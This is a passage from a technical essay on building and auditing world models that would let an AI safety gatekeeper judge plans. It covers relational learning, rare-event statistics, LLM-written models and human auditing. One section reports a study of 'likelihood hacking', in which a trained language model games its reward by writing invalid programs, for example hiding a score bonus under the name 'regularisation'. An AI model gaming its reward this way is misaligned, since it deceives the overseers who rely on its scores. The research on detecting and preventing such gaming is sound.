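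Refitting the weights from scratch took about three minutes, which is far too long when there may be millions of candidates. Kok and Domingos therefore started each refit from the current weights, so it usually needed only a few steps. The slowest remaining part was counting how many copies of a rule are true in the database, so they estimated that number by sampling.

They tested the algorithm on two databases. One describes a university computer science department, with 1,158 people, courses, publications and other objects, and 22 kinds of property or relation. It contains 3,212 true facts out of about four million possible ones. The other has 1,295 citations of 112 research papers, and the main task is to work out which refer to the same paper. The table shows how well each model ranked true facts above false ones, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

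| Model | University | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules as pure logic | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Hand-written rules with learned weights | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Rules and weights learned from scratch | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Best combination of learned and hand-written rules | 0.55 | 0.83 |

On the citation data, nearly all of the improvement came from learning the weights of 26 hand-written rules, and very little came from learning new rules. On the university data, learned rules clearly beat the 94 hand-written ones. When the algorithm tried to refine the hand-written rules, it got stuck at 0.43 because no small change improved them. It did best when it started with no rules and could choose hand-written ones along the way.

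Kok and Domingos's speed-ups cut the thorough search from more than 24 hours to 5.3 hours on 15 dual-processor machines. One of them, evaluating only a sample of the facts, left the ranking as good as before but made the probabilities noticeably worse. This would be acceptable for matching citations, where the ranking matters most, but less so for a gatekeeper, which compares a probability with a limit.

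Later researchers turned to boosting, which learns a series of small decision trees for each relation rather than one compact set of rules. Each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. *Fast Learning of Relational Dependency Networks* (Schulte, Qian and colleagues, 2014) compared two boosting methods with a method that first learns a Bayesian network for the whole database. The table gives the average learning time in seconds for each kind of property or relation.

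| Database | Facts | Bayesian network | Boosted dependency network | Boosted Markov logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 612 | 0.7 | 15 | 19 |
| Geography | 870 | 102 | 27 | 42 |
| Hepatitis patients | 11,316 | 286 | 251 | 230 |
| Molecules | 24,326 | 0.7 | 118 | 49 |
| Film ratings, small | 83,402 | 1.1 | 2,639 | 1,867 |
| Film ratings, large | 1,010,051 | 1.1 | over 24 hours in total | over 24 hours in total |

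Boosting had worked well on small databases but could not finish on the film ratings, which contain a million facts. The Bayesian network method took about a second per relation on the film ratings, because its best probabilities are simple frequencies in the data. Its predictions were competitive with those of boosting. However, it took about 90 times as long per relation on the geographical database, which has fewer than a thousand facts. Schulte and colleagues explain that the method slows down as the number of kinds of property and relation grows. The film ratings have seven kinds and the geographical database has 18, while a model of a hospital might need hundreds.

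More recent methods have brought moderate gains. Feldstein, Phillips and Tsamoura (2023), in *Principled and Efficient Motif Finding for Structure Learning of Lifted Graphical Models*, first look for recurring patterns of connection in the data and use them to narrow the search for rules. On standard benchmarks, their method improved on earlier structure learners by up to 6 per cent in accuracy and up to 80 per cent in running time. Learning an explicit model from partial, noisy observations is intractable in general, so Ge and colleagues answer questions directly from the observations and whatever rules people have supplied, without building a complete model. This avoids the hardest part of learning, but auditors would have no complete model to read.

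These benchmarks measure prediction, but a safety check also depends on cause and effect. If power cuts stop both pumps but are missing from the pump room's records, a learner may find the rule "if pump A is down, pump B is down". This rule predicts well, but it wrongly implies that pump B will stop when an AI switches pump A off.

### When the system grows

Parameters that fit sites of one size can fail at sites of another. Suppose engineers study sites with ten neighbours each and fit a relational logistic model, in which a site with n flooded neighbours floods with probability σ(−4 + 0.5n). Four flooded neighbours give a probability of 0.12, and forty give 0.9999999. The engineers have never seen a site with forty flooded neighbours, so this near-certainty comes entirely from the formula they chose, and other formulas that give the same probability for four neighbours would give a different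 one for forty.

| Model | 4 of 10 neighbours flooded | 40 of 100 neighbours flooded |
|---|---|---|
| σ(−4 + 0.5 × number flooded) | 0.12 | 0.9999999 |
| Each flooded neighbour independently floods the site with probability 0.031 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| σ(−4 + 5 × proportion flooded) | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The models in the top and bottom rows make the same prediction for every site with ten neighbours, so no amount of data from such sites can show which is right.

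Kazemi, Buchman and colleagues, in *Relational Logistic Regression*, give a similar example about people with ten friends. A person might be happy if at least five friends are kind, if at least half are kind, or if at most five are unkind. With ten friends these conditions are identical, but with 20 they require at least five, ten and 15 kind friends respectively. In ordinary logistic regression, the prediction for someone with 20 friends depends on whether the programmer happened to represent "false" by 0 or by −1. Kazemi and colleagues add a separate weight for the unkind friends, so that the condition can be learned from data, but only if the data include people with different numbers of friends.

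In Markov logic, each extra object can multiply the odds of an event, as extra pumps did with the odds of a power cut. With a thousand objects, a factor of 1.01 per object raises the odds 21,000-fold, and a factor of 0.99 lowers them 23,000-fold. In *Population Size Extrapolation in Relational Probabilistic Modelling*, Poole, Buchman and colleagues proved that for a simple class of these models, an event's probability either does not depend on the population size or tends to 0 or 1 as the population grows. In one example, changing a single weight from 0.66 to 0.73 changes which of these two limits the probability approaches.

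Relational logistic models can also surprise their users. In another of Poole and colleagues' examples, the probability rises until the population reaches 18 and then falls, so someone with data only from smaller populations would expect it to keep rising. They recommend plotting how the probabilities in the data vary with population size before choosing a type of model, because fitting the parameters of an unsuitable model will give misleading results.

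### Models that do not depend on size

Jaeger and Schulte studied models that avoid the problem altogether. If a thousand people join Facebook, a prediction about 100 existing members should not change unless we know something about the newcomers. A model with this property is projective. Let Q⁽ⁿ⁾ be the model's distribution over worlds with n objects, where all objects are alike until we have data about them. The model is projective if, for every m smaller than n,

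Q⁽ᵐ⁾ = Q⁽ⁿ⁾ restricted to m of the n objects

If a model is projective, the computer can answer a question about two pumps while ignoring all the others. Jaeger and Schulte found conditions that guarantee projectivity in three families of languages.

| Language | Condition | Allowed | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbLog | Every variable in a rule's conditions also appears in its conclusion | `down(P) :- pump(P), power_cut.` | `flood(X) :- next_to(X, Y), flood(Y).` |
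| Markov logic | All parts of a formula have the same variables | `fails(p) => down(p)` | `power_cut => down(p)` |
| Relational Bayesian networks | No function combines the effects of a varying number of objects | Each pump fails with probability 0.01 | Each flooded neighbour adds to a site's risk |

The conditions are very restrictive. The ProbLog condition allows a shared power cut but rules out floods that spread from site to site. The Markov logic condition rules out both, and Jaeger and Schulte did not know whether any natural application satisfies it. Weitkämper points out that these restricted languages cannot describe any interaction between an individual and the whole population, which excludes epidemics and many other dangers that a gatekeeper would have to consider.

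A better condition would not help much with probabilistic logic programs. Weitkämper proved in *An asymptotic analysis of probabilistic logic programming* (2021) that every projective program is equivalent to one of the restricted kind. Even programs that are not projective behave increasingly like restricted ones as the number of objects grows. For example, if a site floods whenever any of its pumps fails, and each fails independently with probability 0.01, the risk of flooding is 2 per cent with two pumps and over 99 per cent with 500. With enough pumps, the program is practically equivalent to one that states that the site floods.

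Dependence on size is often correct, since a site that needs 500 working pumps is at greater risk than one that needs fewer. Projective models rule out this dependence, but they have the practical advantage that learners can fit them to small samples. Fitting a model to a large database may be infeasible because of the inference it requires, and *The generalised distribution semantics and projective families of distributions* (2022) explains that projectivity lets learners use random subsets instead without distorting the estimates. Weitkämper notes that the developers of Tuffy, a Markov logic system, recommended training on small samples even though Markov logic networks are generally not projective.

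Even with a projective model, the sample has to be random. Jaeger and Schulte warn that people more often collect network data by following links between objects, which over-represents well-connected objects. An engineer who starts at a flooded site and then inspects its neighbours would collect such a sample. Jaeger and Schulte also show that a projective model can give wrong estimates even from random samples if two unrelated facts share one parameter. In their example, samples of two objects lead to an estimate of 1/6, whereas the full data for 100 objects give about 0.005. Giving each fact its own parameter solves this problem.

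### Scaling the weights

A partial remedy is to divide each weight by the number of objects that could contribute, as in the bottom row of the table of flooded neighbours, so that the weight applies to a proportion instead of a number. Weitkämper (2021), in *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression*, proved that as the population grows, the probabilities in relational logistic models with scaled weights settle at values that still depend on the weights, and gave an algorithm that calculates these values. A learner can therefore fit such a model to a random sample and apply it to a much larger population.

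The same scaling can fail in Markov logic, because a single formula links facts with different numbers of connections. Without scaling, the earlier formula "if there is a power cut, pump p is down", with weight 3, gives each pump a 0.95 probability of being down during a power cut. With 100 pumps, the scaled weight is 0.03. This removes most of the distortion in the probability of a power cut, but each pump's probability of being down is now only 0.51 during a power cut, compared with 0.50 at other times. The model has almost lost the shared cause that produces most floods. A model with arrows avoids this because each rule affects only one kind of fact, so its weight can be scaled for that fact alone.

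Scaling is also wrong for some relationships. In an example from Weitkämper, how efficiently a student learns may depend on the proportion of lessons that are good, but whether the student ever learns to read depends more on the number of good lessons. Likewise, if water from flooded neighbours adds up, forty flooded neighbours are more dangerous than four, however many others stay dry. Engineers have to use what they know about the site to decide which case applies, or collect data from sites of different sizes. An AI that connects sites or installs more pumps can also take the system outside the range of sizes in the data.

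### Events too rare for the data

For the most serious dangers, the records may contain no examples at all. If a failure has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in N trials is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

The probability of seeing no failures in N trials, each with failure probability p, falls to 5 per cent when pN is about 3. After N trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that p is below about 3/N. This is why the self-driving car needed three million failure-free miles to confirm a failure rate below one in a million per mile. A single failure would raise the required distance to 4.7 million miles.

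A company with a thousand identical sites could collect three million site-days in about eight years. But if all the sites share an electricity supplier, one power cut stops them all on the same day, so the company has only about 3,000 trials for power cuts. Counting each site separately would overstate the evidence a thousandfold.

The structure of a model can greatly reduce the data needed to learn it. For example, a general rule can state that every substation has the same daily probability of a power cut. If that probability is 0.001, ten years of records from 100 independent substations would include about 365 cuts, which is enough to estimate it to within about 10 per cent. The pump room's own records for those years would include about four. However, if the site's substation is worse than average, the rule will lead the model to underestimate the probability of a cut there.

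A model can also split a rare event into parts that engineers can test separately. Suppose the site gets a backup generator, and the engineers want to show that the power goes out and the generator fails to start on at most one day in 100,000. Showing this by direct observation would take 300,000 days, or about 820 years. But if they know that the power goes out on one day in 1,000, they only need to show that the generator fails at most once in 100 starts. About 300 successful test starts are enough, which they could complete within a year.

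This saving depends on the tests resembling real power cuts. If one power cut in ten comes from a storm that also floods the generator, the true risk is at least one in 10,000, ten times the limit. A year of tests in dry weather would not reveal this.

Assuming independence saves even more data and is even riskier. To show that two pumps both fail on at most one day in a million, the engineers could show that each fails on at most one day in a thousand and multiply the two probabilities. For 95 per cent confidence in both limits together, this takes about 3,700 failure-free days instead of three million. But if an unknown shared cause has a one in 100,000 chance of stopping both pumps on any day, the true risk is at least ten times the limit, and the engineers have a 96 per cent chance of never seeing that cause in those 3,700 days.

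Structure learning has the same weakness. There is about a two-in-three chance that a year of records from the original pump room contains no day with both pumps down. A learner would then have no reason to add a shared cause, because a simpler program with independent pump failures fits the data just as well. The learner would make the same mistake as the engineer who squared the figure from the maintenance logs. The missing rule would have to come from someone who knows how pumps are powered, or perhaps from a language model trained on text about it.

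## Can language models write the models?

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about pumps, so it can propose a power-cut rule before the site has had a power cut. This is the main reason to doubt that progress in rule learning will stay as slow as it has been in SRL.

Most of the new methods follow the same loop. A language model reads a description of a system, records of its behaviour, or both, and writes rules as code. Software then runs the code on recorded situations and compares its predictions with what happened. One contradictory record refutes a deterministic rule but only makes a probabilistic rule less plausible, so the software lowers the probabilistic rule's weight. The language model then receives the failed predictions and revises the code.

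A first draft of the pump-room model might contain only the rule `down(P) :- fails(P)`, which implies both pumps are down one day in 10,000. If both were down on three of 1,000 logged days, the draft fits the data badly, and the language model could look at those three days and propose a shared cause.

### From board games to Atari

Two systems from 2024 established the method. WorldCoder, by Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, learns a Python program while acting in an environment. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that WorldCoder revises the program whenever a recorded step contradicts it or a planner can't find a route to the goal. WorldCoder assumes that an action in a given situation always has the same result, which suits puzzles but not physical equipment such as pumps. GIF-MCTS, by Nicola Dainese and colleagues, searches a tree of alternative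 programs, in which each branch generates new code, improves existing code or fixes a bug.

The method is now cheap and accurate where the rules are exact. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes programs for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four that a language model revised until they correctly predicted the result of every tested move. The Connect Four program, with a standard search method choosing the moves, beat the same language model playing alone by 29 games to 1. The paper's experiments cost about $2 in total in language-model fees. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that people can inspect, replay and verify such code independently of the model that wrote it.

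PoE-World (2025), by Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues, extended the method to Atari games and to probabilistic predictions. It uses many short programs, called experts, instead of one long one, and multiplies their weighted predictions together. Progress is fast. On one measure used for games, Mind-Studio (2026) scored 48.7 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for PoE-World.

### OneLife

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes OneLife, a system that tries to learn the rules of a dangerous and partly random game from a single playthrough. OneLife plays a version of Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. It receives the game's complete state as text.

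A player who acted at random would die before seeing much of the game, so a language model chooses the actions. Khan and colleagues told it what such games usually contain, such as enemies and tools, but not the rules of this one. Software then compares the state before and after each step and lists what changed, and a language model writes short pieces of Python, called laws, to explain each change.

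Every law has a precondition and an effect. For example, the law for making a stone pickaxe applies if the player chooses that action and has at least one piece of wood and one of stone. Its effect removes one of each and adds a pickaxe. Other laws allow several outcomes, such as a skeleton staying where it is or moving one step.

Several laws may predict the same quantity. If φᵢ(v) is the probability that law i gives to the value v, and θᵢ is the law's weight, the combined prediction is

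P(v) = ∏ φᵢ(v)^θᵢ / Z

where the product covers the laws that apply and predict this quantity, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A law with weight 0 has no effect, so learning can switch off wrong laws. This resembles Markov logic, since the logarithm of the product is a weighted sum. But here Z covers only the possible values of one quantity instead of every possible world, so the learner avoids the huge sums that make Markov logic slow to train.

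Multiplying predictions can understate rare risks. Suppose the language model writes two versions of the same law, and each gives a pump a 0.01 probability of failing. If both have weight 1, the combined probability is 0.01² / (0.01² + 0.99²), or about 0.0001. The combined probability is 0.01 only if the weights add up to 1, and learning such weights requires enough records of failures.

Khan and colleagues tested the laws by mixing the true next state of the game with six to ten false ones, such as one where the player has made a tool without the materials.

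| Method | True state ranked first |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.5% |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% |
| OneLife's laws with PoE-World's way of learning weights | 10.8% |
| OneLife's laws without learned weights | 13.0% |
| OneLife | 18.7% |

OneLife beat the PoE-World version, a strong baseline, in 16 of 23 scenarios. Both used the same exploration and the same laws, so the comparison measures only how well each learned the weights. However, OneLife still ranked the true state first less than one time in five.

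OneLife also picked the better of two plans in all three planning tests. In one test, the true score was 2.0 for making a sword before fighting zombies and 1.0 for fighting at once. OneLife's model predicted 2.03 and 1.67. It overestimated the worse plan's score by two thirds, an error that could mislead a gatekeeper.

Khan and colleagues chose Python because language models write it much better than the probabilistic version of PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. They suspect that the models saw too little probabilistic PDDL in training. ProbLog is also rare compared with Python, so models may write it poorly too. This problem is probably temporary, since Claude has now written 180 million lines of formal proofs. Until it is solved, a verifier will often have to analyse ordinary Python, which is harder than analysing a ProbLog program.

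### The missing shared cause

OneLife assumes that every quantity in the next state is independent of the others, given the current state and the action. This assumption fails in the pump room. With steps of one day, OneLife could get each pump's probability of stopping right and still understate the flood risk ninefold, like the engineer who had only the maintenance logs. More data would not help, because no choice of weights can make the two pumps' stoppages correlated within a step. Shorter steps could help, since the power could go out in one step and stop both pumps in the next, but only if someone has included the electricity supply in the state.

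Lymperopoulos and colleagues built CASSANDRA to represent such links. A language model writes code for the predictable effects of an action, such as the cost of a new oven, and proposes a Bayesian network for random quantities such as customer numbers. A search then changes the network's arrows to increase the score

log P(data | arrows) / N − λ₁ × (number of arrows) / (number of variables)² + λ₂ × log P("yes")

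where N is the number of recorded steps and the two λs set the importance of the last two terms. The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises extra arrows. P("yes") is the probability that a language model answers "yes" when asked whether the arrows agree with a written description of the environment.

A term like the last one could protect a true rule that the data do not yet support. A year without a power cut is 0.69 times as probable under a program with the power-cut rule as under one without it, so such a year is only weak evidence against the rule. A complexity penalty might still remove the rule, unless the language model's judgement outweighs the penalty.

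CASSANDRA's results show how much these links between random quantities can matter. In a simulated coffee shop, a planner using the full model finished 50 days with an average of 9,951 in the bank, compared with 4,853 using a model that treated the quantities as independent. The two models' prediction errors did not differ significantly. In a simulated theme park, 95 per cent of businesses survived 50 days with the full model, compared with 29 per cent with the model that assumed independence.

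The language model's knowledge also made a large difference. When the search started from a random network and did not use the language model's judgement, the coffee shop finished with only 1,670. The full search found that satisfied customers raise the number of customers on the same day, an effect the description did not mention. It also added a false arrow between the stocks of coffee and milk.

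But CASSANDRA can only connect variables it receives, so it could not add an electricity supply that nobody had recorded. It also modelled links between only six variables in each simulator. *Code World Model* (2026) summarises work by Aidan Curtis and colleagues, who had a language model guide the search for probabilistic programs in environments where part of the state is hidden. Lymperopoulos and colleagues say this approach has mainly worked in simple settings.

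### Starting from a written description

A gatekeeper may have to judge plans for which no records exist, so the language model would have to write the world model from a text description. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) divides this job among several agents that all run on one language model. A researcher searches the web for facts missing from the description, a developer writes the code, and two testers check it, one with unit tests and the other by attempting tasks in the simulated environment.

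Hu and colleagues tested the system on descriptions of 103 planning domains, using the language model GPT-4.1-mini. The share of programs that ran rose from 46 per cent with a single attempt to 93 per cent, and the average score for matching the reference rules rose from 39 to 75 per cent. Preconditions were the weakest part, at 64 per cent. Other tests used simulated physics and text games. They also trained a small language model on the system's successful runs, which raised its scores by an average of 31 per cent over those before training.

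The web search could help in the pump room example, since a pump manual would probably mention the electricity supply. But if the developer overlooks blocked inlets, testers that run on the same language model may well overlook them too.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (November 2026) bears most directly on safety. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues asked five language models to turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal models. Of the 135 results, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference model. The average F1 score, which combines how much of the reference a generated model reproduces with how much of the generated model the reference supports, was 0.37 out of 1.

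Claude Opus 5 produced a valid model every time but matched the reference only once in 27 attempts, while Llama 3.3 70B matched it nine times. Opus mostly lost points by adding detail, such as bid levels in one game that the instructions had excluded. In open-ended situations, four of the five language models instead left out much of what the reference contained.

The scores may understate the language models' ability, because a game with more detail than the reference isn't necessarily wrong and the language models wrote the games with their reasoning switched off. But the results also varied when they should not have. Djaffal and colleagues gave each language model the same prompt three times for each game, and only four of the 45 pairings of language model and game matched the reference all three times. In a workplace case, Llama wrote eight states when the description named India and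 16 when it named the United States.

A gatekeeper's decision could therefore depend on which draft it received. Developers could ask for many drafts and approve a plan only if it is safe under all of them, although this would not catch a hazard that every draft omits. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have good methods for checking whether a generated environment runs correctly, but have done much less work on whether it is faithful to the real one.

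In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) don't write an executable model. They use a language model to simulate the environment, with notes compiled from past records for reference. People can read the notes, but the language model determines what happens next, so a verifier would have no program to analyse.

Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower task in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*. They gave language models a written constraint and a complete list of variables, and asked them to express the constraint as a logical formula. Software then compiled the formula into a circuit that restricts a neural network to permitted combinations of outputs. The formulas were often similar to those of human experts, though the results depended on how detailed the description was. Mistakes in a formula sometimes had little effect on the network's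 predictions.

Bortolotti and colleagues score a formula by comparing the combinations of facts it permits with those the correct formula permits. This score could hide a serious omission in a safety model. Suppose a pump is down if and only if it has failed or the power is out, and a language model leaves out the power. The correct and incorrect rules each permit four of the eight combinations of the three facts, and they share three, so the incorrect rule gets an F1 score of 0.75. But if the incorrect rule is used for both pumps, the calculated flood risk is 0.0001, which is eleven times too low.

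### Statistical models of real data

Language models can also write the kind of models that statisticians use. Dürr (2026), in *AutoStan*, had a coding agent, Claude Code, write and revise models in Stan, a widely used probabilistic programming language. The agent kept a change if it improved the predictions for test data that the agent could not see. The score was

−(1/N) Σ log P(yₙ)

where P(yₙ) is the probability, or probability density, that the model gives to test observation n. Lower scores are better.

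On artificial data with about 6 per cent extreme outliers, the agent began with a straight line. Within 11 revisions it had added a curve, noise that varied from place to place, and a separate component for the outliers, whose share it estimated correctly. The score fell from 2.16 to 1.23, compared with 1.14 for the process that generated the data. The only real data came from a season of German football, for which the agent began with a standard model that gives each team separate attack and defence strengths. Its revisions lowered the score from 1.566 to 1.543.

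*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) applies the loop to real data from neuroscience and pharmacology. Its method, ModelSMC, keeps a population of simulator programs and weights each by how well it explains the data, while a language model proposes changes to the programs. The method is meant to sample programs from the posterior, which is roughly what Bengio's cautious gatekeeper needs.

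A language model trained to get high scores may learn to get them by writing invalid programs. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small language model for writing programs that gave a high probability to data sets of three yes-or-no values. A valid program divides a total probability of 1 among the eight possible data sets, so the logarithm of the probability it gives to any of them can't be above 0. By the fifth training step, some programs' probabilities did not add up to 1. The highest rewards reached 20, the maximum the researchers allowed. Some programs counted the same data twice, and others added a bonus to their score under a harmless-sounding name such as "regularisation".

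With funding from ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, Karwowski and colleagues proved that a restricted language prevents this. Programs in the language must use each data point exactly once and can change their score only through proper probability distributions. Of 1,163 existing Stan models, 62 per cent would fit a practical version of the language with at most minor changes. AutoStan has a similar weakness because the generated program itself outputs the probabilities that determine its score, although Dürr did not train the agent on that score.

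### Rare events

The restricted language ensures that a program's probabilities add up to 1, but they can still be wrong. None of the studies in the table checked whether events to which a program assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 happen about that often.

| Study | What the programs described | Was the state given? | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneLife | A survival game | Yes, completely | Ranking of next states, distance from the true state |
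| CASSANDRA | Two business simulators | Yes, as named variables | Prediction error, success of plans |
| Agent2World | Planning domains, simulated physics, text games | No, only descriptions | Match with a reference, prediction and control |
| Djaffal and colleagues | Games and written situations | No, only descriptions | Validity, match with a reference |
| Bortolotti and colleagues | Written logical constraints | Variables given | Permitted combinations, accuracy of predictions |
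| AutoStan | Artificial data and one football season | Variables given | Average predictive score |
| Karwowski and colleagues | Artificial data | Variables given | Whether probabilities add up to 1 |

Rare events have little effect on average scores. Suppose AutoStan compared the correct pump program with one that treats the pumps as independent, and scored both on whether the site floods each day. The independent program understates the flood risk ninefold, but its expected score is only about 0.0015 worse. That gap is smaller than the 0.0025 by which one of Dürr's models beat the true process, probably because repeated revisions had fitted it to the test data. A test set of 200 days also has an 80 per cent chance of containing no floods, in which case the independent program would score better and AutoStan would keep the wrong model.

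The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that safety-critical failures may never appear in a fixed set of training data. Researchers could test how well language models account for such missing events by using a simulator whose rules they know. They could remove every flood from the training records, ask a language model to write a program, and check whether the program includes the cause of floods and what probability it gives them. If the true risk were one in a thousand per day, a million simulated days would contain about 1,000 floods, enough to measure that risk to within about 6 per cent and compare it with the program's figure.

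## Can people tell whether a model is right by reading it?

Language models can write rules much faster than people can check them, so auditing may become the slowest step in building a world model. Dalrymple's plan relied on teams of people to read the model and find its mistakes. They would have to look for three kinds of error.

| Question for the auditor | Example of an error | Difficulty for a reader |
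|---|---|---|
| Does the line mean what its author intended? | `power_cut` is true whenever both pumps stop together, whatever the reason | The name looks right |
| Is the line true? | The power goes out one day in 500, not one in 1,000 | Only the records can settle it |
| Is anything important missing? | There is no rule about blocked inlets | The reader has to think of inlets unprompted |

### Misleading names

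McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. A researcher who does this assumes what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and may mislead himself and others. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes McDermott's remedy: call the program's main loop G0034 and see whether the researcher can still convince anyone that it understands something.

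The same treatment turns the pump program into this:

```
g0(a).
g0(b).
0.01::g1(P) :- g0(P).
0.001::g2.
g3(P) :- g0(P), g1(P).
g3(P) :- g0(P), g2.
g4 :- g3(a), g3(b).
```

The verifier still calculates a probability of 0.0010999 for `g4`. The rules show that `g2` stops both pumps at once, but nothing connects it with electricity, so it could equally well stand for a faulty control computer.

A wrong name may do no harm until someone uses the model for a new purpose. Suppose a language model estimated `power_cut` from days when both pumps stopped together. Power cuts account for 0.0004 of the 0.001, and blocked inlets account for the other 0.0006. The calculated flood risk is still correct. Then an AI proposes to replace some safety equipment with a backup generator that starts 99 times in 100. The model's calculated flood risk falls to 0.00011 with the generator. Because a generator does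 not unblock an inlet, the true figure is about 0.0007, more than six times as high.

Specifications can have misleading names too. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) points out that researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to test, which has led to headlines about computers that read better than people. Similarly, a specification called `site_safe` might only limit flooding, and a plan that met it could still electrocute the operator.

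Familiar names can also interfere with logical reasoning. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) describes experiments by Vinter and colleagues on computer scientists trained in Z, a formal specification language. When a specification referred to real things, participants tended to reason informally about those things instead of following the rules. They also tended to think a rule was relevant to a case because the two used the same words. It may therefore help an auditor to check what the rules imply under neutral names, then restore the real names to check whether the rules are true.

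### Reasoning shortcuts

A symbol can end up with the wrong meaning even if its author chose the name carefully. When a neural network turns images into symbols for logical rules to use, developers often train it only on the final conclusions, because nobody has labelled the images with the correct symbols. The network can then assign the wrong symbols to images and still get every conclusion right. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

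Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for both red lights and pedestrians, so its network may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, and the car will still stop correctly. But if engineers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which is allowed to cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians, the vehicle could run someone over. In another of their examples, a network reads three handwritten digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by reading every digit as zero.

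An auditor who read the driving rules would find nothing wrong with them. Tests of the car's decisions would reveal the problem only if they included a case where red lights and pedestrians require different actions. The auditor would have to compare the symbols with the images.

The network may also show no sign of doubt. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, use the example of a network that reads two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and a program that determines whether the digits differ. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 always gets the right result. Someone who knew only the results could not tell which reading was correct, so the network should be equally unsure. But most such networks give each symbol its own independent probability. If p and q are the probabilities that the first and second digits are 1, the probability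 that they differ is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

For a pair that does differ, training pushes this number towards 1, which it reaches only if one of the two probabilities is 1 and the other is 0. If the network is uncertain and outputs p = q = 0.5, the number is only 0.5. Training therefore makes the network certain of one reading, which may be the wrong one.

van Krieken and colleagues built networks that can represent links between symbols. Such a network can give both readings a probability of 0.5 and still be certain that the digits differ. Engineers can then look up or label the symbols it is unsure about. In this example, one labelled digit would be enough, provided the network reads all zeros alike.

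Marra and colleagues list other remedies, all of them partial. Developers can train the network on labelled symbols, but someone has to choose suitable symbols and label the examples. A pretrained model can do the labelling with less effort, but the network may learn its mistakes. Extra rules exclude some wrong readings, but not necessarily all of them. Users can correct individual symbols if they understand them.

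### How well people catch mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a readable model helps people notice its errors. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats, and most participants had a formula to help them. Some saw how the formula worked, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight features of a flat, but both versions made the same predictions for all but one flat.

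An important test used an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced it too high because it did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. The last column of the table shows how seeing the formula affected people's corrections to this price, with effect sizes calculated from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Effect of seeing the formula |
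|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Real New York prices | Smaller corrections, by about 0.2 standard deviations |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Smaller corrections, by about 0.3 standard deviations |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated all the prices before they saw the formula | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning that the flat was unusual | Smaller corrections without the warning, by about 0.4 standard deviations; no significant difference with it |

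In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting its output, so they had a good idea of how it worked, but they were no better at recognising when it was wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, and the effect of the warning supports this explanation. The participants were members of the public, so engineers might do better, and the experiments covered only one kind of model.

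The study also provides some evidence for readable models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could invent the three-bathroom flat because the formula showed that it overvalued bathrooms, and they note that such analysis would have been harder with a black box. The formula's details hindered people who were trying to estimate a price but helped those looking for a flaw, which is closer to an auditor's job.

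However, Siu and colleagues gave people a task much closer to auditing, and they did poorly. The study asked 62 people to check rules for a simulated game of capture the flag. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, which can express, for example, that a player must always avoid one area and reach another within a certain time. Participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, whether some plan could follow them and lose, or whether no plan could follow them.

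On average, participants judged 45 per cent of the sets of rules correctly. Half the sets were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants usually judged rules to be valid, even when the rules allowed a loss. This bias is dangerous in a safety audit, where the most serious mistake is approving a bad model.

Thirteen of the participants were familiar with formal methods. Familiarity was associated with somewhat better scores, but these participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Translating the symbols into English or arranging the rules as a decision tree made no significant difference. The rules were short, with 17 to 49 symbols. The pump program is about the same size, with 27 names, numbers and variables.

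All the participants were new to this task, so experienced auditors would probably do better. People also seem to find it easier to understand a single statement than to work out everything it permits. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied misconceptions about linear temporal logic, a related language. According to Siu and colleagues, participants in that study tended to do well at translating formulas into English, but made many mistakes translating English into formulas. In another study, students in a class on formal specification recognised symbols in Z correctly 89 per cent of the time, but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63 per cent.

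Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that described formal specifications as interpretable. None of the papers had tested this on anyone other than its authors.

### Missing causes

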